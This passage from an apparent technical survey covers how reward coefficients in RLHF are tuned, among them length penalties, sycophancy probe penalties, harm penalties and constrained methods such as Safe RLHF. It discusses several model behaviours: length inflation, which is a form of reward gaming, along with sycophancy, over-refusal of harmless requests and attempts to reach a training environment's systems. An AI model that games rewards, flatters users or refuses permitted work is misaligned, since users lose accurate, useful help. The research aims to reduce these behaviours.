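| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty on correct answers, strength 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers, strength 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
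| Reward multiplied by a length factor | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

On MATH500, the length factor gives a higher score with fewer tokens than either no control or the 8,000-token limit, so the developer can drop those two. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.2 saves 84 tokens on MATH500 but lowers the score by 15.5 points, while the score on AIME24 stays at about 41. A developer who validated only on hard problems would have missed this drop, so it helps to plot each main type of prompt separately.

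The developer still has to choose a point on the frontier. They might require a score of at least 87 on MATH500, choose the setting that meets it with the shortest answers, and then run a finer sweep around that setting. Finally, the developer runs the chosen setting once on the test set. If the result is disappointing and they adjust λ in response, the test set has become a second validation set, and the final check needs new prompts.

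### Length penalties

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length accounted for much of the measured improvement from RLHF. Researchers had known for years that RLHF made answers longer, but most treated it as a side effect. The paper's experiments used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, which are weak by current standards, and three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). Training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Among answers of similar length, 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

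They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Language models acted as judges, and they may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term kept the policy away from repetitive padding, so that it had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

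They also tried several ways to limit length. The win rates below are against the model from standard training, and a dash marks runs where the reward did not rise.

| Change to training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 tokens, 44% wins |
| Leave out long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | – | – |
| KL term three times as strong | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
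| Rescale the rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |

The length penalty added (1 − length / N) · σ to the reward, where N was roughly the starting model's average length and σ a running standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT, an answer therefore lost one standard deviation of reward for every 100 extra tokens. The reward model's scores there correlated with length at 0.72, so a penalty this large probably cancelled most of what the policy could have learned from them. Singhal and colleagues had similar trouble with other versions of the penalty, and stricter versions generally did worse. These results don't show whether the policy would have trained well with a much weaker penalty.

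The best result came from balancing the Stack preference data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred. The resulting model averaged 148 tokens and beat the standard one 57% of the time. The same change gave a 44% win rate on RLCD, so it doesn't help in every setting.

It is hard to tell from these win rates how much quality the shorter answers lost. The 72-token answers on RLCD may have been worse, or the judges may have disliked their brevity. A developer who tuned λ_length on such a win rate would tend to choose too small a value. Length-controlled win rates are safer for tuning.

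Sometimes no value in the sweep is acceptable. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that subtracting a length penalty lowered task performance at every λ tested, because the policy could gain reward by shortening its answers whether or not they were right. The paper instead multiplies the reward by 1 / (1 + α · length / average length), where the average is over a group of answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer with a reward of zero then gains nothing by being short.

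Others still subtract a penalty but limit its effect. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a penalty whose size can't exceed α. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any α below 1 ensures that a long correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one. The developers set each problem's length budget at the median length of correct answers from earlier versions of the model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives a bonus for conciseness only to high-quality answers. These limits rule out some bad settings before the sweep starts, but the developer still has to tune the penalty's strength.

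### Weights for several attributes

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* tuned its weights (0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence) on RewardBench's existing comparisons. Once the reward model has rated every answer on each attribute, trying new weights takes only arithmetic.

Verbosity had no weight in policy training, but an appendix shows that the researchers penalised it when measuring the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. They searched for the best weights on all five attributes and arrived at a verbosity weight of −0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model and −0.33 for the 340-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model's score, a point of verbosity subtracts half as much as a point of correctness adds. However, complexity has a weight of +0.55, so an answer rated one point higher on both complexity and verbosity gains 0.15 overall. Copying the −0.4 into a reward with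 no complexity term would penalise long answers far more heavily than the original combination does.

The size of a weight can also be a poor guide to its influence. In the human ratings, helpfulness had a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence only 0.65, since nearly all the answers were coherent. Multiplying these by their weights (0.65 for helpfulness and 0.45 for coherence) gives 0.83 and 0.29, a much larger gap than the one between the weights. Helpfulness and correctness were correlated at 0.94, so moving some weight from one to the other would barely change the ranking of answers, and the search can't have determined those two weights very precisely.

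Results from the trained models give mixed support for the weights. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the average answer was 1,497 characters long, compared with 1,514 before, so answers did not get longer without the verbosity penalty. The score on MT Bench, a test of conversational ability, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. But the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers rather than repeating common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspect this happened because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Another model, trained with DPO on answers chosen using the same weights, scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA. Tuning on ready-made comparisons can't reveal differences like this, because they arise during policy training.

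### A sycophancy penalty sized by its spread

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman set a coefficient with a rule instead of a sweep. They train their probe as a classifier on labelled examples, then remove the final function that would keep its output between 0 and 1. The resulting sycophancy score S has a scale unrelated to the reward's.

To find a λ, they collected a calibration set of poems and had a language model write 32 pieces of feedback on each, without telling it what the user thought of the poem. They calculated the standard deviation of the reward and of the sycophancy score over the 32 answers, averaged each over the poems, and chose λ so that

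λ · (average spread of S) = 0.75 · (average spread of r).

If the sycophancy scores have a spread of 3.0 and the rewards have a spread of 1.2, λ is 0.75 × 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.30. A larger spread in the rewards would raise λ proportionally.

The factor of 0.75 reflects a decision to weight the original reward more heavily than the penalty. If the two vary independently, the penalty accounts for 36% of the variance in the combined score. The rule gives no estimate of how much sycophancy will remain. It also relies on feedback to users who had given no opinion, and sycophancy scores may vary more when users have given one.

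Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty on 300 poems, using best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. The model commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked it, and once after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. The researchers then took how often this was true when the user liked the poem and subtracted how often it was true when the user disliked it. The difference would be about zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always followed it.

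As N increased, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalty. The probe therefore detected something that carries over to open-ended feedback, at least for this reward model. However, the experiment tested only one λ and measured only sycophancy. A model that was equally harsh about every poem would also have a small gap, so a developer would need to measure the quality of the feedback before adopting this λ. Papadatos and Freedman leave the trade-off with performance to future work.

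### Harm penalties

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses a switch instead of a harm coefficient. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each giving a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the safety score if Meta has tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe answer or if the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. When the switch selects the safety score, helpfulness can't make up for a dangerous answer, as it could in a weighted sum.

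Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 to filter unsafe answers. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but send more harmless ones to the safety model. The prompt tags are a second safeguard for unsafe answers that the threshold misses, but an unsafe answer that scores above 0.15 on an untagged prompt gets no safety penalty.

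Even with a switch, the two models' scores must be on the same scale. Meta converted the scores back into log-odds and then standardised them, partly to balance the reward against the KL term. Suppose an unsafe answer has a safety score of 0.14, and a safe answer to the same prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.10. Their log-odds are about −1.8 and −2.2, so the unsafe answer gets the higher reward. Developers who use a switch need to check for such cases around the threshold.

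Mu and colleagues return to a weighted sum for their Rule-Based Rewards, but fit the weights to rankings that they construct themselves. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model writes four answers to order. If the model should refuse the request, one answer is an ideal refusal, two are refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one contains the forbidden material. The written policy determines their order. The researchers then choose the weights w that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

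max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)),

where R is the helpfulness reward model's score plus the weighted safety features. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1.

Because R includes the reward model's score, the fit adjusts to that score's scale and biases. If the reward model gives the forbidden answer 2.4 and the ideal refusal 0.6, the safety features have to favour the refusal by 2.8. If the scores were ten times as large, the features would have to favour it by 19, and the fit would produce larger weights. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop. Before any policy training, the researchers check on held-out prompts how often a faulty answer outranks the ideal one. If this happens too often, they can add features or change the model. About 300 prompts per type of response were enough for a low error rate.

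In a human evaluation, the model trained this way gave safe answers 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing 97.0% of harmless requests. The model trained on human safety ratings was safe 100% of the time but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. A model trained only for helpfulness was safe 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of harmless requests. The evaluators were members of the research team, but they didn't know which model had written which answer. Only 70 of the prompts called for a firm refusal.

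Mu and colleagues compare the models by F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, and the rule-based model scores highest at 97.1. Using F1 involves a judgment about how much safety matters, because it gives the two rates equal weight. A developer who would accept at most 1% unsafe answers would have to choose the model trained on human ratings, which has the lowest F1 of the three.

The researchers also tried setting weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then multiplying them all by ten. Both versions made the model refuse more harmless requests than the fitted weights did, but hand-set weights could also make it safer. The model trained with the multiplied weights was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings and refused far fewer harmless requests. Fitting weights to rankings therefore gives one reasonable tradeoff between safety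 and refusing harmless requests, and a developer with stricter safety requirements may prefer another.

### Weights in recent reports

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits weights in a similar way on a larger scale. Its rubric has 329 items, but many describe behaviour that rarely came up in the experiments, so there was little data for fitting their weights. The language model to be fine-tuned scores candidate answers on the rubric and ranks them, and a linear model learns weights that reproduce the rankings. The weights therefore reflect the language model's own judgement, whereas Mu and colleagues' rankings follow from a written policy. To check the resulting reward, the researchers compared it with established reward models on prompts about helpfulness and harm. For Gemma and Qwen models, the reward agreed with the established models about as often as those models agreed with each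 other, but for GPT-OSS it agreed less often.

Some published coefficients look more like design decisions than fitted values. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports them for several training runs. In one, an answer whose reward is no better than its group's average is penalized for length beyond 32,768 tokens, with the deduction growing to 0.25 over the next 16,384. Better answers are exempt. In a run that taught the model to use tools, the reward is mainly the share c of required criteria that the model meets. If the model causes a side effect that nobody asked for, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25. A model that meets every criterion then earns zero, the same as one that meets none but causes no such side effect. Any attempt to reach the system behind the training environment earns −0.25.

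Rules like these cap the reward for a bad answer, so the developer can work out in advance how answers will rank. The rules still need testing on held-out prompts, because a deduction that ranks answers correctly may be too small to change the model's behaviour, or so large that the model avoids difficult tasks.

### Costs and interactions

Sweeps that train a full policy for each combination of coefficients quickly require a lot of compute. Singhal and colleagues needed about 32 GPU-hours per policy, even with small models and a method that trains only a fraction of the parameters. At that rate, testing five values for each of three coefficients would take 125 runs and about 4,000 GPU-hours. In *HelpSteer2*, one PPO run on a 70-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of 32 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 256 GPU-hours, so the same grid would take 32,000 GPU-hours.

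Tuning the coefficients one at a time would cut the grid to 13 runs, but it can miss interactions between them. Suppose a harmless question sounds dangerous. A full answer of 300 tokens gets a reward-model score of 2.0, and the harm classifier wrongly gives it an H of 0.2. A refusal of 40 tokens scores 1.4 and has an H of 0. With a λ_length of 0.001 alone, the full answer wins 1.70 to 1.36. With a λ_harm of 2 alone, it wins 1.6 to 1.4. With both penalties, the refusal wins 1.36 to 1.30, an over-refusal that testing each coefficient separately would miss.

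When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, probably because refusals are short. Length and harm penalties can therefore both favor shorter responses, so a developer who has tuned one should retune it after adding the other.

Best-of-N sampling lets the developer test many combinations of coefficients with little compute. The developer generates a set of answers to each validation prompt once and stores their reward, length, sycophancy and harm scores. To test another combination, the developer only has to recalculate the totals and see which answers score highest. This can rule out most of the grid and leave a handful of candidates for policy training. Those candidates still need training because a policy under training can produce kinds of answers that the base policy almost never gives. Other methods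 adjust the coefficient during training, so the developer chooses a limit instead of sweeping over λ.

### Overfitting the validation set

The more settings a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best score is partly luck. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If all the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate the true win rate by an average of 2.6 points with five settings and 4.4 points with 25. Testing every setting on the same prompts reduces this effect because the settings share some of their error, but random variation between training runs adds to it. Mu and colleagues found that results after reinforcement learning varied so much that they averaged five checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from the end of each run.

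Measuring rare faults takes far more data. If 1% of answers are harmful, 500 prompts will produce about five harmful answers, and a setting that halves the rate will produce two or three. With a difference that small, a developer could easily pick the wrong setting.

Held-out sets are often used both to choose settings and to report results, as RewardBench was in *HelpSteer2*. NVIDIA's researchers also used MT Bench when selecting among PPO checkpoints, taken every four steps over 64 steps, and then reported MT Bench as a result. Mu and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay, which keeps fitted weights small, using the error rate on what they call the test set. This reuse probably didn't change the results much, and Mu and colleagues evaluated their trained models on other prompts. The risk of distorted results grows when a team reuses one validation set for months and tries hundreds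 of settings.

As a precaution, the developer can treat all settings within one standard error of the best as tied and choose the one with the smallest coefficients. The developer then evaluates that setting on the untouched test set and reports the result even if it is worse.

Testing on new prompts doesn't correct for a biased judge. Meta compared successive versions of Llama 2 using the same reward models that had supplied the training reward. Because these reward models might favour Meta's models, it also had GPT-4 compare the final version's answers with ChatGPT's. Llama 2 still won more than 60% of the time, but by a smaller margin than with Meta's reward models as judges.

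## Setting a limit on harm and letting training find the coefficient

Tuning λ_harm means training several policies to see the effect of each value. With a constrained method, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the coefficient until the policy meets that limit.

The main argument for this approach is that people can judge a limit more easily than a coefficient. A safety team can debate whether one harmful answer in a thousand is acceptable, and outsiders can check whether the model stays within that rate. Hardly anyone can say whether avoiding a harmful answer is worth 2 points of reward-model score or 20, and the right number changes whenever the developer retrains the reward model. In the antibiotics example, multiplying the scores by ten made the harmful answer win again. With a limit, training would have raised λ_harm until harmful answers were rare enough.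 Once the policy is safe enough, training can also stop raising the penalty and let it shrink, which leaves more weight for helpfulness.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm separately. The workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference.

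The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model C, which scores how harmful an answer is. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where answer 1 is the one the workers ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the answers in order. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. They are needed because comparisons alone leave the offset of the scores arbitrary, and a limit of zero would then mean nothing. With the labels, a cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a worker would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

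### From the limit to a moving coefficient

Ideally, no answer would ever have a cost above zero. Since training can't check every possible answer, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

maximise the average of r(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ b,

where b is the limit. Let J be the average cost minus b, so that J is positive when the policy breaches the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ, a coefficient that training adjusts by itself, turns the constraint into a penalty:

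maximise over policies, and minimise over λ ≥ 0, the quantity (average r) − λJ.

If J is positive, raising λ lowers this quantity, so λ grows and reducing harm earns the policy more reward. If J is negative, lowering λ reduces the quantity, so λ shrinks towards zero. The policy and λ are in equilibrium when the policy just meets the limit, or at λ = 0 if it meets the limit without a penalty. At any moment, the policy trains on the weighted sum r − λC, because its answers can't affect the constant λb.

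Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. After each policy update, the rule for λ is

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · J,

where α is a learning rate and J comes from a moving average of recent costs. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive.

Dai and colleagues also divide the combined signal by 1 + λ, so the policy trains on

(r − λC) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost, 1 / (1 + λ) and λ / (1 + λ), add up to one. Without the division, a λ of 20 would make the signal so large that the KL term would have little effect. With it, a rising λ reduces the weight on helpfulness as well as increasing the weight on harm.

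The table below shows three updates using the settings from Dai and colleagues' third training round: λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. The average costs are invented and change much faster than they would in real training.

| Update | Average cost | J | λ before | λ after | New weight on reward | New weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
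| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.35 | 1.21 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the first update, ln λ goes from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, which makes λ 1.22. By the second update, the policy is safer but still over the limit, so λ rises by less. In the third, the average cost is below −3, so λ falls.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which is small by current standards and often gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest policy with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

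| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Learning rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains came from new prompts and labels as well as from adjusting the multiplier during training.

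To isolate the multiplier's effect, the researchers trained policies with seven fixed coefficients: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca's. The two smallest coefficients improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three largest did the opposite. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

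In theory, a fixed coefficient should be able to match the moving multiplier, because the exact solution to the training problem depends only on the final r − λC. A developer who knew the final λ could use it from the start and get the same policy. The multiplier may have beaten the seven fixed values because the sweep was too coarse to include the best one, or because changing λ during training helped an imperfect algorithm. It also didn't require a separate run for each value.

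### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

A policy can meet an average limit and still give many harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation and gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe. In the paper's test of the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF, the average cost was −12.5, but 9.4% of the answers scored above zero.

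Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), penalises the average of max(C, 0) instead. The answer with a cost of −10 now counts as zero, so the average in the example is 2.5 and the breach remains visible. During training, safe answers contribute only their reward, while unsafe ones contribute (r − λC) / (1 + λ). The multiplier follows

λ_new = min(λ_old + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max),

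so it can rise or stay where it is, but never fall.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The table gives their main results.

| Starting model | Method | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
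|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No safety training | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The cost scores come from the same cost model that supplied the training penalty, so GPT-4's verdicts are more independent evidence. Both measures rank the methods in the same order, but GPT-4 rated far more answers unsafe. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, which were mostly different in the two evaluations.

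Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to setting a limit on every answer, but the proof lets λ grow without bound. In practice they cap λ at λ_max, so some answers can still exceed the limit. Because λ never falls, if the cost model wrongly flags a batch of harmless answers, the penalty stays higher for the rest of training.

### A limit that holds on new prompts

A policy that meets the limit on the training prompts may exceed it on others. Training selects the policy partly for its low harm scores on those prompts, so its average score there is probably lower than it would be on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets some prompts aside for a safety test after training.

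The policy passes if

average cost + t · (standard deviation / √m) ≤ b,

where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The developer chooses an error probability δ, which determines t. Suppose δ is 10%, the limit is 0, and the test answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 6. With 400 prompts, the upper bound is −0.5 + 0.39 = −0.11, and the policy passes. With 100 prompts, it is −0.5 + 0.77 = 0.27, and the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter version of the limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

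If the assumptions hold, the chance of releasing a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. One assumption is that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which can fail if attackers send unusual prompts or users' habits change. The guarantee also covers only a single test, so a developer who retrains after a failed test needs new test prompts. Because the limit applies to an average, safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

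Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training prompts and a δ of 10%. Every policy passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 9.5%, so the result is consistent with the 10% guarantee but is not a strong test of it. They also tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on a larger model, with one run per limit. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest but failed at −9 and −12.

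### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

The update rule for λ can be hard to control because the size of each step depends on λ. If the average cost stays 5 above the limit and α is 0.04, λ needs about 46 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1. Six more updates take it to about 22, and the next one takes it to about 1,750. λ will therefore respond slowly to new harm if it has shrunk during a safe period, and it can grow explosively once it is high. Developers can cap λ or lower α, but then they have to tune those settings.

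Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the updates and train on

(average r) − λ · max(J, 0),

with λ fixed throughout. The penalty is zero while the policy meets the limit and applies at full strength when it doesn't. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if

λ ≥ R_max / ε,

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. To see why, suppose the best policy exceeded the limit by more than ε. Its total would be less than R_max − λε, which is zero or below. A policy that met the limit would pay no penalty, so its total would be its average reward. If that reward isn't negative, the policy that met the limit would do better, which is a contradiction.

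The last step fails if rewards can be negative, as Bradley-Terry scores often are. A compliant policy might then have an average reward as low as −R_max, so λ must be at least 2R_max / ε for the same argument to hold. With rewards between −5 and 5 and a permitted excess of 0.1, the published condition gives a λ of 50 and the corrected one gives 100.

Pandit and colleagues choose λ by trying several values instead of using the formula. This brings back the tuning that constraints were meant to avoid. With λ varying between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, fell below the harm threshold. With λ fixed at 30, all answers did, but many useful ones lost much of their reward. These λ values can't be compared with Safe RLHF's, because the cost here is a probability between 0 and 1. The limit still applies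 to the average cost.

The new method also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. The researchers trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective, and human evaluators judged the policies' answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
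| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the cost model improved safety by 11 points, and changing only the objective improved it by 6. Changing both improved it by almost 30. The test prompts and the classifier's training data both came from the researchers' own collection, so the test probably favours the new cost model. Even so, better measurement of harm seems to matter at least as much as how training sets λ.

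### Applying the limit when answers are generated

All these methods need a new training run whenever the limit changes. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the policy unchanged and use the limit to choose among its answers.

They first draw 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and score them with the reward and cost models. For any λ, they can estimate the average cost of the ideal policy by weighting each answer in proportion to

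exp(β · (r − λC)),

where β is the optimisation strength. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which it equals the limit. The search is so fast that the researchers repeat it on 10,000 resampled versions of the data in about two minutes. They then choose a λ near the top of the resulting range, in case users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. (For agreement with the user's view, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty in closed form.)

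Best-of-N sampling returns the candidate answer with the highest r − λC. The reasoning behind λ applies to complete answers, so the same λ is only a reasonable guess for methods that use a reward to steer each token as the model writes.

Since the method can recalculate λ for any limit, it also reveals the price of each one. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B with best-of-20 sampling:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
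|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Lowering the limit from −4.00 to −4.25 almost triples λ, and lowering it again to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten. Increasing λ reduces the average cost at a rate proportional to the variance of the costs. Once the weighting favours the safest answers to each prompt, little variance is left, so λ must rise much more to achieve the same reduction. A developer who picks −4.50 because it sounds only slightly stricter than −4.25 will give up far more helpfulness for each unit of harm avoided. Checking the resulting λ is a good way to catch this.

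When the researchers scored answers with separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calibrated λ gave the best trade-off among the methods that leave the policy unchanged. Safe RLHF did better still, and best-of-20 has the further drawback of generating 20 answers for every prompt. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N answers barely changed with λ, even between no penalty and one well above the calibrated value. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge does not clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Alternatively, the differences may have been too small for the judge to detect, since at a limit of −4 the penalty lowered the average cost only from −3.50 to −4.13.

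### What people still have to choose

Safe RLHF sets a limit on average cost, and no formula converts a target rate of harmful answers, such as one in a thousand, into that limit. An average cost of −3 could mean that every answer has about a 5% chance of being unsafe, or that half the answers are very safe and half are harmful. Developers therefore have to try a limit and count the harmful answers. The limits also tend to reflect what a model can already do. In the 2026 experiments, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a limit of −4 because its average cost was already low, while the Qwen model of the same size had a more lenient limit of 0.8.

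The zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model depends on its 14 harm categories, one of which is "Controversial Topics, Politics", and on how the workers applied them. Pandit and colleagues label any answer that could help someone cause harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. A limit of zero would therefore allow different answers under the two policies. The high-confidence method trains its cost model only on comparisons, which don't tie zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Its guarantee therefore applies to a score with an arbitrary zero.

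Safety labels don't ensure that the cost model's zero point separates safe answers from unsafe ones. On 1,000 labelled answers, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave positive costs to all 534 unsafe answers, but also to 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% on their own test data. The two groups may have used different versions of the cost model or different thresholds. If the zero point is as far off as Pandit and colleagues' results suggest, a cost limit of zero is much stricter than it looks and could push the policy towards refusing harmless requests.

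The errors on the 1,000 answers probably come from something other than the loss function, which Pandit and colleagues blame. One possible cause is the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words, which they also describe. For example, it rated an answer unsafe even though the answer told the user to call a locksmith or wait. Their case against the loss function is that five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. They calculate that the comparisons can raise a safe answer's cost to 0.1 just because another answer is even safer. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the labels aren't outnumbered, and the safe answer in the example would have a cost of −0.45.

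A policy's average cost depends on the prompts it is given. Suppose its answers have an average cost of −8 on ordinary prompts and 4 on dangerous ones. If 20% of the training prompts are dangerous, the overall average is −5.6, which meets a limit of −3, so λ falls. If half are dangerous, the same policy averages −2, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts in every round, so even their two rounds with a limit of −3 didn't set the same standard.

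Constrained training can handle several limits at once, each with its own multiplier. A developer could set a separate limit for dangerous prompts so that low harm scores on ordinary prompts can't offset high ones on dangerous prompts, but would need enough prompts of each kind to estimate both average scores.

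## Deriving the sycophancy penalty from a limit on agreement

A developer can calculate the sycophancy coefficient that meets a limit instead of adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. Shapira and colleagues require that training not make a policy agree with users' false beliefs more often than it did before, and they derive the smallest penalty that meets this limit.

As with a limit on harm, the limit on agreement determines the coefficient, which adjusts when the reward model is retrained. If training wouldn't increase agreement on a prompt, the coefficient is zero and the reward is unchanged, whereas a fixed λ_syc would still apply.

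### Why training can raise sycophancy

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Because training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β · r), agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers. For any one prompt, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β · r), and both Z and the covariance refer to answers from the starting policy. The covariance is positive when agreement and high reward tend to occur together.

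Let p be the starting policy's agreement rate, m₁ the average of exp(β · r) among its agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among its correcting answers. The identity then becomes

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

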